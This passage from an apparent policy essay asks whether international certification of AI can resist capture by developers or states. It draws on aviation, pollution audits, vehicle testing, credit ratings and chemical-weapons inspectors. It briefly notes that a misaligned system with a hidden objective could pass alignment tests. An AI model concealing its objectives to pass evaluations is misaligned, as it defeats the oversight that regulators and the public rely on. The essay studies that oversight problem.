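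However, a rival may reject a safe system to gain an advantage. China's airlines didn't resume commercial flights with the MAX until January 2023, about two years after Europe had approved it, and China was in a trade dispute with the United States for much of that time. Outsiders could not easily tell how much of the delay was due to safety concerns. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical products, forbids its members to repeat one another's tests, partly to stop them from politicising the process. If the United States and China routinely rejected each other's AI certificates, other countries would learn very little from a rejection. A rejection might also provoke retaliation, as Canada found in 2026 when the United States threatened its aircraft industry.

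Trager and colleagues recognise that the most powerful states' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear weapons. Their plan has home governments inspect leading developers, to keep rivals from learning technical secrets as some states reportedly did through the IAEA. But other countries would then have to rely on what the developer and its government told them, as EASA and Canada did when they accepted MCAS. Letting foreign inspectors run their own tests would give other countries better evidence but also more opportunity to spy.

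The plan also excludes AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services. A government could therefore prevent other states from checking its most dangerous system by developing it for one of these services.

### A product that doesn't have to dock

A country can close its airspace to an aircraft or detain a ship in port. But people abroad can use an AI model over the internet, and if its developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy it. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods.

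Refusing to accept another state's certificate also protects a country less with AI than with aircraft. A passenger in Europe was safe from the MAX once it stopped flying there. A misaligned AI system could harm Europeans from a data centre in the country that certified it, perhaps even before its developer released it. For the most serious risks, therefore, other states would need to be able to stop a developer from building the system, not just from selling it to them.

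Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to a port, because they are physical and developers need large numbers of them. States that make chips or chipmaking equipment could refuse to supply a country whose regulation is weak, which would also discourage developers from moving there the way shipowners change flags. But most states don't control any important part of that supply, and an export ban would have little effect on a country that could make enough chips itself.

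Few countries are ready to judge a foreign AI system. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the rules in twenty jurisdictions, counting the European Union as one, that have influence over AI but no frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the European Union legally required developers to evaluate their models. Almost all the bodies that evaluate AI lacked the power to act on their findings.

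A single large market might still influence developers everywhere. Boeing, for example, agreed to improve the MAX's sensor data after EASA's review. Schwab and colleagues report that researchers disagree about this. Some expect companies to sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents for Europe, which would leave people elsewhere no safer. Others argue that the safety measures in Europe's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that separate versions would cost too much. If the second group is right, countries without their own inspectors could benefit from Europe's checks.

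### The Manchester Compact

The latest plan for international checks is the "Manchester Compact" on AI, which the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for on 30 November 2026. He hopes to agree it during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, puts the Manchester summit in November 2027.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Finally, AI should serve beneficial purposes such as science and medicine, and be kept from bad actors. Burnham also offered other countries the help of the UK's AI Security Institute, which was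 due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

The announcement left out most of the details that would determine whether such checks could work. It didn't specify who would choose and pay the experts, what access they would have, whether they could stop a release, whether one country could reject another's findings, or whether the checks would cover military systems. These gaps are normal in an opening proposal, and the institute's standards may fill some of them. But Britain plans to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so other governments have no British law to use as a model.

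Independent experts may not be enough. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter to Burnham in which the institute warned that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Foreign experts could check a developer's security or incident reports, and might resist pressure that a domestic certifier would yield to, but they would have no better way to establish that a system was aligned.

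Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, whose declarations don't legally bind its members. If the two countries agree to independent checks, they will still have to decide who hires the experts, and each will have reason to prefer experts who depend on it.

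## Do inspectors favour whoever pays and chooses them?

The company under inspection usually chooses the inspector and pays the fee. The best evidence on what happens when somebody else does both comes from a pollution-audit scheme in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed the rules for about half of the plants in the scheme and left the rest alone.

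### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in its wastewater and boiler smoke, and report to the state's pollution regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

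Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. At the lower price, some auditors were presumably recording readings they had never taken.

The trial covered 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions during 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for new rules. Each of these plants had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate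 quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare reports with independent readings in both groups.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
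| Back-check readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Auditors under the old rules reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. Duflo and colleagues considered two innocent explanations: plants might have been cleaning up just enough to comply, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level plants already met. In either case the back-check readings would have clustered there too, and they didn't.

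Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because honest reports changed a plant's behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% when the excess was less than half the limit.

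### Which of the reforms worked?

The trial shows that the package worked, but not how much random assignment, central payment, back-checks and pay for accuracy each contributed. There were too few plants to test each part separately, and the parts depend on one another. Auditors paid a flat fee would still have a reason to be lenient if plants could choose them. If nobody checked the readings, a randomly assigned auditor could collect the fee without visiting the plant, or take a bribe.

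Some weaker evidence bears on the individual parts of the new rules. Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firms reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. So the new rules did not simply attract more honest firms, and extra income did not make firms more careful everywhere. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules also jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. But all the auditors under the new rules switched to the new pay at the same time, so some other change that season could have caused the jump.

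Each year, roughly 30% of the plants filed no audit report. The share was similar in both groups, and the main findings held after statistical corrections for the missing reports. Duflo and colleagues estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, but call these figures tentative. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years if, for example, back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

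### Competition among vehicle testers

Gujarat's auditors competed for clients, and plants could shop for a lenient one. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examines how much competition matters, using vehicle emissions tests done by licensed private garages in New York State. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by letting their cars pass. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to that garage the next year, and might also take repair work, which is worth far more than the test, elsewhere.

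The researchers analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010 and counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles. After they allowed for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood, each additional rival was associated with a pass rate slightly less than 0.1 percentage points higher. Only 7% of cars failed, so each extra rival led a garage to pass about one in every hundred cars that should have failed.

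The effect is small, and because the study was not an experiment, garages with many neighbours may differ from isolated ones in ways the data didn't record. But competition explains the pattern better than the alternatives do. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, didn't pass more cars when they had neighbours. Competition also didn't raise the pass rate for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely than other drivers to switch garages when rivals were nearby.

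Competition also had almost no effect on cars from model year 2001 onwards, which were harder to pass dishonestly. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the codes in a car's computer, but this also resets several of its self-checks, which take many miles of driving to complete. Older cars could take the test with two checks incomplete, but newer ones with only one. The stricter rule left garages less room to compete by being lenient. Alignment tests give evaluators much more room to be lenient than either rule gave mechanics.

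New garages responded to nearby rivals more strongly than established ones did. This is a reason for caution about bringing many new AI evaluators into the market quickly, and about the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark propose, in which private regulators would compete for AI companies' business.

### Credit ratings and the Brumadinho dam

The same arrangement failed at much greater cost in the financial crisis of 2008. Banks that sold mortgage-backed bonds had chosen and paid the agencies that rated them. According to the US commission that investigated the crisis, Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The downgrades don't prove favouritism, since many people with nothing to gain from high ratings also misjudged the housing market.

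Comparisons between agencies provide stronger evidence. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Investors paid one agency and the rated companies paid the other. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Bennett and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn, who found that ratings rose when a third agency entered the market, much as pass rates rose among New York's garages.

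The second failure was at a dam near Brumadinho, Brazil, that held back waste from an iron-ore mine. In 2018 the Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, declared the dam stable. Vale, the mine's owner, had hired and was paying it. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed 270 people. TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated a safety factor of 1.09, where 1 means a dam is about to fail, and experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. One of the engineers told Brazilian police that he had felt pressured to sign and feared losing the contract. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the collapse.

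A measurable standard didn't protect the people below the dam. The engineers could accept a lower safety factor than the experts had recommended, so they didn't need to falsify it. A numerical limit makes a certifier harder to capture only if someone other than the certifier and its client sets the number. But neither failure shows how often paid inspectors give in to their clients, because a refusal to certify that prevents a disaster rarely makes the news.

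### When a good reputation is enough

Companies often get honest answers from inspectors they pay, partly because a certificate from a known liar is worthless. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) works out mathematically when concern for reputation is enough to keep a certifier honest.

In his model, a new producer arrives each period with one item to sell. Its quality, q, lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The producer knows q but buyers don't, and they pay what they believe the item is worth. A certifier can measure q at a cost c, and charges a price p. A producer who buys an honest certificate therefore ends up with q − p.

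Only producers with good items will pay for a certificate. Suppose everyone above some quality cut-off does. Buyers then expect an uncertified item to have half the cut-off quality, the average of everything below it. A producer exactly at the cut-off gains nothing from a certificate, so the cut-off minus p equals half the cut-off, and the cut-off is 2p. Uncertified items therefore sell for p. The certifier serves a share 1 − 2p of producers and earns an average of (1 − 2p)(p − c) per period.

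Now suppose that the certifier will sell a false certificate of perfect quality. A producer below the cut-off would get p without a certificate and 1 with the false one, and so would pay a bribe of up to 1 − p. But buyers discover the true quality when they use the item, and they never trust that certifier again. Honesty pays if future earnings are worth at least as much as the bribe:

δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − 2p)(p − c) ≥ λ(1 − p)

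Here δ is the discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives one period from now. The term λ, which is at most 1, is the fraction of a bribe's value that the certifier enjoys. It is lower for indirect favours, such as extra consulting work, than for cash.

Honest certification therefore has to be profitable. A certifier that barely covers its costs has little to lose, and Strausz finds that the price most favourable to honesty is higher than the one a monopolist would choose. Having one certifier do all the work also helps, because competitors divide the future earnings while each can still collect a whole bribe. If inspection costs nothing and λ is 1, the formula gives a minimum discount factor of about 0.85 for a single certifier and about 0.92 for two that share the work equally.

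Strausz applied this reasoning to the US law, passed after the Enron scandal, that restricted auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audit. He thought the law might make capture more likely, since it reduces what an auditor gains from staying honest. That seems right if the consulting income depends on the auditor's reputation, but wrong if one client can withdraw that income whenever it dislikes an audit, as Enron could with Arthur Andersen.

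In *Informational opacity and honest certification*, Pollrich and Wagner use a later model to argue that a certifier is also harder to capture if it reveals less precise information, because this limits the bribes that are feasible. This would probably help less with an AI system's launch, where nearly all of a certificate's value comes from the pass itself.

### An invented AI certifier

Some invented figures illustrate how Strausz's reasoning could apply to AI. Suppose a certifier earns a profit of $20 million a year and has a discount factor of 0.9. Next year's profit is worth $18 million to it today, the following year's $16.2 million, and so on, for a total of $180 million. Strausz assumes that a false pass always comes to light. A false alignment certificate might not, so suppose the chance of exposure is 30% and exposure would end the business. The certifier's expected loss from giving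 a false pass is then $54 million.

If the launch is worth $1 billion to the developer, the developer could offer the certifier several times its expected loss from exposure and still profit. Even if exposure were certain, the certifier would lose only $180 million. With a 30% chance of exposure, the certifier would need to earn about $370 million a year for its expected loss to equal the value of the launch.

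The developer might not have to offer anything. If it supplied half of the certifier's profit and would go elsewhere if it were refused a pass, refusing would cost the certifier $90 million, compared with an expected $54 million for a false pass. In Strausz's model the certifier keeps its future business by being honest, but a client who chooses the certifier can make honesty cost more than a false pass.

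This calculation omits much of what keeps real certifiers honest. Fraud can lead to prison, and no fee makes up for that. Many engineers and auditors take pride in their work and would refuse at any price. Anyone who saw the evidence could also expose a false pass by speaking out. The developer has its own reasons to avoid releasing a dangerous system, although it may sincerely believe that the certifier is being too cautious. The figures therefore don't show that a certifier would issue a false pass, but they do suggest that a treaty shouldn't rely on reputation alone when a launch is worth far more than the certifier.

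### Who controls AI evaluators now

AI evaluators already depend on developers for more than money. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that evaluators relied on the goodwill of companies for access to their systems and sometimes for funding. Governments fund public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and some other evaluators have philanthropic grants. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish such grants from the free credits that AI and cloud companies give researchers to use their models and computers. A grant normally lasts for an agreed period, but a company can withdraw its credits.

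Developers also decide who may test a model before release, which version they see and for how long. Most evaluators get no more access than an ordinary user. Those with early access usually get a few weeks at most, and often get only days. Early access helps evaluators do useful work and win more of it, so a developer could reward or punish an evaluator by granting or withholding access, without paying anything. Auditors in other industries have firmer rights of access. Raji and colleagues found that every audit system they surveyed had some way for auditors to see confidential information.

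Whether an evaluator can publish its findings usually depends on a private contract. Brundage and colleagues write that developers and evaluators negotiate these contracts case by case, and that regulators and the public rarely see the terms. Some developers mention outside testing without naming the tester. Raji and colleagues cite an audit of HireVue, which makes hiring software, as an example of how a company can distort a consultant's work if it controls publication. More open arrangements are possible. For example, METR has read a company's unredacted safety document and stated publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

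None of this proves that AI evaluators have softened their findings. If they have, they might not notice, since people can adjust to a client's expectations without intending to. A confidential survey of evaluators, like the one Boeing ran among its authorized representatives, would be a cheap way to start looking for pressure on them.

Back-checks would be better evidence, but they are harder for AI than for waste water. The second evaluator would need the same version of the model, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes update a model during an evaluation. Two honest evaluators can also get different results because of small differences in prompts or settings. A treaty body that paid evaluators for matching a back-check, as in Gujarat, might reward luck or encourage evaluators to copy one another's methods. And if both evaluators used tests that a system with a hidden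 objective could pass, they would agree on the wrong result.

National institutes face a related problem when they test together. Adan and colleagues found that, in three joint exercises by an international network of ten institutes, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the UK, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model. Its experts may have had real influence over the test but been unable to repeat it. To check one another's certificates under a treaty, each state will need its own computing power and access to the model. Otherwise, it will have to trust whoever ran the test.

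### Would licensing evaluators help?

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let anyone act as an evaluator without a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on overriding state laws, which is a separate issue from who may evaluate models.

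AI has few qualified evaluators, and requiring a licence could keep out new ones or let a government exclude its critics. A licence also doesn't guarantee honesty, since Gujarat's auditors were certified and New York's garages were licensed.

But if inspectors need a licence, the authorities can take it away. In 2010 New York audited its garages nearly 7,000 times, and these audits and consumer complaints led it to revoke 66 inspection licences and suspend 109. Strausz's model relies on the public to abandon a certifier it catches lying. That works poorly if the developer chooses the certifier, because a developer that wants an easy pass may prefer one with a reputation for leniency. If evaluators need no licence, one that is exposed as lenient might even gain business.

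Under the bill, an evaluator's bad report can't by itself stop a developer from launching a model. This gives developers less reason to corrupt evaluators, but it also makes honest evaluators less able to prevent a dangerous launch.

### Insurers, levies and governments

If developers shouldn't pay their own evaluators, somebody else must. An insurer that covers a developer's accidents has good reason to want an accurate report, because it will pay if the report is wrong. Brundage and colleagues expect insurers to offer better terms to businesses that choose audited AI models, and cite a recently proposed underwriting standard along these lines.

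However, an insurer only has to worry about losses up to its policy's limit. If that limit is $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $500 million accident as in a catastrophe that costs a thousand times more. It might also cover a risky developer if the premium were high enough. Insurers are therefore better placed to pay for checks on frequent, limited harms than on the disasters that most concern the drafters of AI treaties.

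A levy would come closer to the Gujarat design. Every developer would pay into a common fund under a fixed formula, and a separate body would assign and pay the evaluators. No single developer could punish an evaluator by withholding its fee, although developers could still lobby together for a lower levy. If a few large companies supplied most of the money, the fund should collect it well in advance, so that none could threaten to stop paying during an evaluation.

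Of the options, the levy has the most evidence behind it, but that evidence is limited. The researchers in Gujarat raised the money for the central pool themselves, so they didn't test whether auditors would be as independent if industry financed it. They also had 42 audit firms working in the first year, whereas AI has only a few specialised private evaluators, often with different expertise, so there is little scope to choose one by lot. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn about a client, and that would probably suit AI. But a long assignment gives the evaluator and the developer's staff more time to grow close.

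Assigning evaluators could also make it possible to have many of them without encouraging leniency. Strausz's model supports having a single certifier, and the New York study suggests that rivalry encourages leniency, but a single certifier would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to control the results. In Gujarat, many audit firms worked without competing for the plants' favour, because the plants couldn't choose among them.

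If the government paid the certifier, the developer would no longer control the fee, but it would still control access unless the law required it to let the certifier in. There is little evidence on whether government payment would make findings more honest. Some American states test vehicles at their own stations, but Bennett and colleagues studied only private garages in New York and didn't compare them with state stations. A government may also be less neutral about AI than about car exhausts. If it wants a system approved for economic or military reasons, its control of the certifier's budget would let it apply more pressure than any developer could.

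## Can a certifier refuse a powerful state?

A government can pressure a certifier it doesn't fund, including one in another country, by threatening something the certifier's own government values, such as an export industry. The United States made this kind of threat against Canada in 2026, over business jets made by the American company Gulfstream.

### The Gulfstream dispute

At the start of 2026, four Gulfstream models were waiting for Canada's transport department, Transport Canada, to validate their US certificates. The department had the right to refuse or to ask for more data (Lampert and Shepardson, 2026, *Transport Canada certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800 jets after Trump spat*). The European Union had approved all four by April 2025, according to The Deep Dive's *Canada Certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800 Jets, Closing Aviation Dispute With Washington*.

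| Model | US approval | Application to Canada | US exemption on fuel icing | Canadian approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G500 | 2018 | About 2020 | No | 15 February 2026 |
| G600 | 2019 | About 2020 | No | 15 February 2026 |
| G700 | March 2024 | 2024 | Until the end of 2026 | 23 February 2026 |
| G800 | April 2025 | 2024 | Until the end of 2026 | 23 February 2026 |

The application dates come from Lynch's *Transport Canada Certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800* (2026). The main technical worry was ice, which can form in an aircraft's fuel system and starve the engines of fuel. In 2024 the FAA temporarily exempted the G700 and G800 from some of its fuel-icing rules. Gulfstream could sell the jets immediately but had to prove by the end of 2026 that their fuel systems worked properly in icing conditions, 620 CKRM reported. John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, told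 The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026) that Transport Canada was concerned about fuel freezing on all four models and hesitated to follow the FAA.

On 29 January President Trump wrote on social media that Canada had "wrongfully, illegally, and steadfastly refused" to certify the jets. He said the United States would decertify all aircraft made in Canada until Canada certified them, and threatened a 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft. Bloomberg's *Trump Threatens Canada With More Tariffs Over Jet Snag* (2026) noted that the threats endangered the biggest market of Bombardier, Gulfstream's Montreal-based competitor. White House officials later said the president meant only new aircraft, which exempted the more than 5,400 Canadian-built ones already registered in the United States.

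Canada's transport minister, Steven MacKinnon, responded on 3 February. "I do not interfere with this process, obviously," he said, and added that he had "checked in" with it, according to CKPG Today's *Transport minister will ‘not interfere’ with plane certification despite Trump threat* (2026). His department told Bloomberg that it wanted a solution that protected safety "while maintaining market access on both sides of the border". Market access has no bearing on whether fuel freezes, so the department was evidently considering trade as well as safety.

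A week later the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, said he thought the issues with Canada had been resolved and the approvals were coming. Canada approved the G500 and G600 on 15 February. *Transport Canada certifies Gulfstream G500 and G600 jets* (Morrison, 2026) reported that the minister's office was still discussing the other two with the FAA on 20 February. Canada approved those three days later. MacKinnon denied that political pressure had led to the decisions, telling reporters that "there were applications in."

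### What the timing can and cannot prove

The timing suggests that the threat influenced Canada's decision. If Canada had been equally likely to approve the G500 on any day of a six-year wait, the chance of approval in the 17 days after the threat would have been less than 1%. Gradek also thinks the threat changed Transport Canada's position.

But approval was more likely on some days than on others. Fliegerfaust's *Gulfstream certification* (2026), a trade blog's account, notes that on 10 December 2025 Transport Canada issued a special condition for the G500 and G600 on flying without normal electrical power. The agency's engineers were therefore working on both models seven weeks before Trump's post, and may have been close to finishing. The approvals came with additional requirements covering the fuel system and operation after long exposure to cold. Niles, in *Canada Certifies G500, G600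 With ‘Additional Requirements’*, could not tell whether Gulfstream had already met them.

The G700 and G800 approvals are harder to explain, because Gulfstream had applied for them about four years after the other two, yet Canada approved all four within eight days. A single technical solution for similar fuel systems could explain the timing, but so could a single political decision. An investigator trying to tell which would need to know what Transport Canada learned between 29 January and 23 February. New test results from Gulfstream would support the minister's account. If the engineers had no more evidence in late February than in January, the threat would be the more likely explanation.

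Even if the threat worked, Canada did not necessarily approve an unsafe aircraft. Britain has also accepted the G700 without full compliance. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Type-Certificate Data Sheet UK.TC.A.00038 for Gulfstream GVI* (2026) lists an approved deviation from the rules under the heading "Fuel Feed Icing Threat". Trump's threat of 29 January targeted only Canada, so a competent regulator could evidently reach the same decision without being threatened.

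In early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, there was no public sign that Gulfstream had met the icing condition or that the FAA had given it more time. In November Gulfstream's president, Mark Burns, urged the FAA to supervise the riskiest tests and leave more of the routine work to manufacturers. He described the G800's certification as a better, more collaborative process, according to AIN's *Gulfstream’s Mark Burns Pushes for Evolving Aircraft Certification Process* (2026). The G800 is one of the two models that the FAA certified before Gulfstream had shown that the fuel system could cope with ice.

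### Was Canada protecting Bombardier?

By contrast, Trump wrote in August 2026, after trade talks between the two countries collapsed, that Canada had refused to certify Gulfstream's jets for ten years because it wanted "100% of the market" for Gulfstream's Canadian competitor. The ten-year figure was wrong, since even the G500 had been certified in the United States for less than eight years when Canada approved it. Canada's industry minister, Mélanie Joly, had also been inaccurate in January when, according to AviationPros' *Canada Says Jet Certification Trump Complained About is ‘Underway’*, she called the applications "absolutely recent".

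Some evidence supports Trump's charge. Eleven other authorities accepted the G700 within a year of its US approval, including the EU's, even though France's Dassault also makes business jets. Bombardier gained from every month that Gulfstream couldn't sell its latest models in Canada. When asked whether Transport Canada had delayed the approvals to protect Bombardier, a spokesperson gave a general answer about reviewing all aircraft for safety and suitability for Canada's climate.

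Gradek rejects the charge. He attributes the delay to Transport Canada's loss of experienced staff to retirement and transfers, and to its becoming stricter after the crashes of the 737 MAX, which he says the agency had more or less rubber-stamped. On his account, Canada was doing what critics of the MAX had wanted foreign regulators to do. It had found a question that the FAA had left open and was insisting on an answer.

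Suppose a regulator delays an approval for a long time, angers a foreign government, and then suddenly grants the approval under threat. The public record would look much the same whether the regulator was honest and gave in or was protectionist and was forced to act fairly. These motives are hard to tell apart because a real safety concern can also serve commercial interests. Under an AI treaty, a state whose system failed a foreign review would almost certainly allege protectionism, and other states would struggle to judge the allegation unless the reviewer had published its reasons before the dispute began.

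The threat also put pressure on the FAA, because Trump was proposing that the United States withdraw safety approvals for trade reasons. Cameron Doerksen, a bank analyst, called this a dangerous precedent and doubted that the FAA could legally do it. When reporters asked Bedford about the threat, he didn't make clear whether he would carry it out, but complained that Canada might be putting too few resources into reviewing American products. A powerful state can therefore pressure its own certifier to reject foreign products, as well as pressure foreign certifiers to accept its products.

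Canada's approval of Gulfstream's aircraft did not end Trump's threats against Bombardier. On 7 September, Trump declared that the company could no longer sell its aircraft in the United States unless it built them there, according to Reuters' *Trump says Canada’s Bombardier cannot sell in US unless it builds there* (2026). He dropped that threat in October. Reuters' *Trump drops threats against Canadian jet maker Bombardier, citing U.S. jobs* (2026) attributes the change to lawmakers from Kansas, where Bombardier employs 1,500 people in Wichita and a Republican senator faced a difficult election. Bombardier's American workforce seems to have protected it more than Canada's approvals did.

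### The removal of José Bustani

Member states can put pressure on an international body even though it has no export industry to threaten, because they choose its head and pay its bills. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and weapons stores under the treaty that bans chemical weapons. In 2000, its members unanimously reappointed its first head, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, a year before his first term ended. His second term was to last until May 2005.

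In early 2002 the United States decided to seek Bustani's removal. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior official for arms control, travelled to The Hague to demand his resignation. American officials accused Bustani of financial mismanagement and a confrontational style. The United States supplied 22% of the organisation's budget and reportedly threatened to stop paying. Bustani refused to resign, and in March a no-confidence motion against him failed in the organisation's executive council.

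The United States then called a special conference of all member states. On 22 April, 48 of them voted to dismiss Bustani, 7 voted against and 43 abstained. Abstentions didn't count, so the motion easily passed the required two-thirds, although fewer than half of the 98 states taking part had supported it. Most governments that disliked removing him were evidently unwilling to vote against the United States.

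Bustani believed he lost his job because he was trying to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have sent his inspectors there and might have weakened the American case for war. Bolton maintained that Bustani was simply a bad manager. The organisation did have money troubles, partly because states with chemical weapons were slow to reimburse it for inspections. Its members voted without an independent inquiry into the charges, so the dispute about motive is unsettled.

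Bustani took his case to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003 it ruled that the dismissal was unlawful. The tribunal reasoned that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, but would offer little protection if member states could end it whenever they liked. It awarded him his pay for the rest of the term and €50,000 in moral damages.

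The ruling came 15 months after the vote, when his successor had been in office for a year and the invasion of Iraq was over. In principle, it set a useful precedent. But the organisation paid the damages, so the United States, which had campaigned for his removal, got what it wanted with almost no penalty.

The United States had already limited what the organisation could do on American soil. Its 1998 law implementing the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. A state that accepted inspection of its AI laboratories could write similar exceptions into its own law, and would then seldom need to pressure the certifier.

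### The inspectors in Iraq

The United States had less success with two other inspectorates a few months later. In November 2002, UN inspectors returned to Iraq to look for weapons of mass destruction. Hans Blix, by then retired from the IAEA, led the search for chemical and biological weapons and for missiles. Mohamed ElBaradei, his successor at the IAEA, led the search for a nuclear programme. The US government had said publicly that Iraq had such weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

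Blix later recalled that Vice-President Dick Cheney warned him, shortly before the inspections resumed, that the United States would not hesitate to discredit the inspectors. American officials then pressed their case in public and supplied intelligence about suspect sites. Blix's teams made 731 inspections at 411 sites and found no stockpiles. The US secretary of state had presented activity in satellite photographs as evidence of concealment. In February 2003 Blix told the UN Security Council that this activity could just as easily have been routine.

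On 7 March, ElBaradei told the Council that documents purporting to show that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic, and that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. The invasion began less than two weeks later. American investigators searched the country afterwards and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

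Blix also criticised Iraq, saying in January 2003 that it was not cooperating fully, and he privately suspected that it still had some weapons. But he refused to claim more than his evidence showed. His teams could gather that evidence themselves because they could visit the sites the intelligence agencies had named.

Circumstances also put them in a stronger position than Bustani. Blix's commission drew its budget from a share of Iraq's oil revenue, so no member state could cut off its funding. The Security Council was divided, and France and Russia would probably have resisted any move to dismiss him. The United States was also asking the Council to support a war, and removing the chief inspector in the middle of his work would have made that support harder to win.

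Still, a certifier can keep its integrity and have no power to make a state comply. The inspectors' independence didn't prevent the invasion. Their findings probably made it harder for the United States to win the Council's support, but in practice the United States could invade without the Council's permission.

The United States later tried to stop ElBaradei from winning a third term. The *Washington Post* reported in December 2004 that American officials had intercepted his phone calls with Iranian diplomats and searched them for material to use against him. No other country on the IAEA's board joined the campaign. The United States gave it up in June 2005, and the board reappointed him. The contrast with Bustani suggests that whether a certifier's head keeps his job depends heavily on how many other states will take a small diplomatic risk to support him.

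### Doing Business

The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports show how a certifier can give in to pressure even when nobody dismisses its head. From 2003, the Bank ranked countries each year by how easy their laws made it to run a company. Governments cared about the ranking because investors read it, and many changed their laws to move up.

In 2021 WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the Bank, published an investigation into altered data. It found that Chinese officials had repeatedly complained about their country's rank while the Bank was seeking more capital from its members and expected China to play an important part in the negotiations. Shortly before the 2018 edition came out, the draft ranked China 85th, down from 78th the previous year. Aides to the Bank's president and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, pressed the team to look again. The team changed several of China's scores,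 and the published report ranked it 78th.

WilmerHale also found improper changes in the 2020 edition that helped Saudi Arabia displace Jordan at the top of the list of most improved countries. Several employees told the investigators that they hadn't objected because they feared retaliation from their superiors.

Georgieva denied wrongdoing. By then she was running the International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose board reviewed the evidence and found that it did not conclusively show she had played an improper role. Her personal responsibility remains uncertain, but the Bank accepted that the data were wrong and stopped publishing *Doing Business*.

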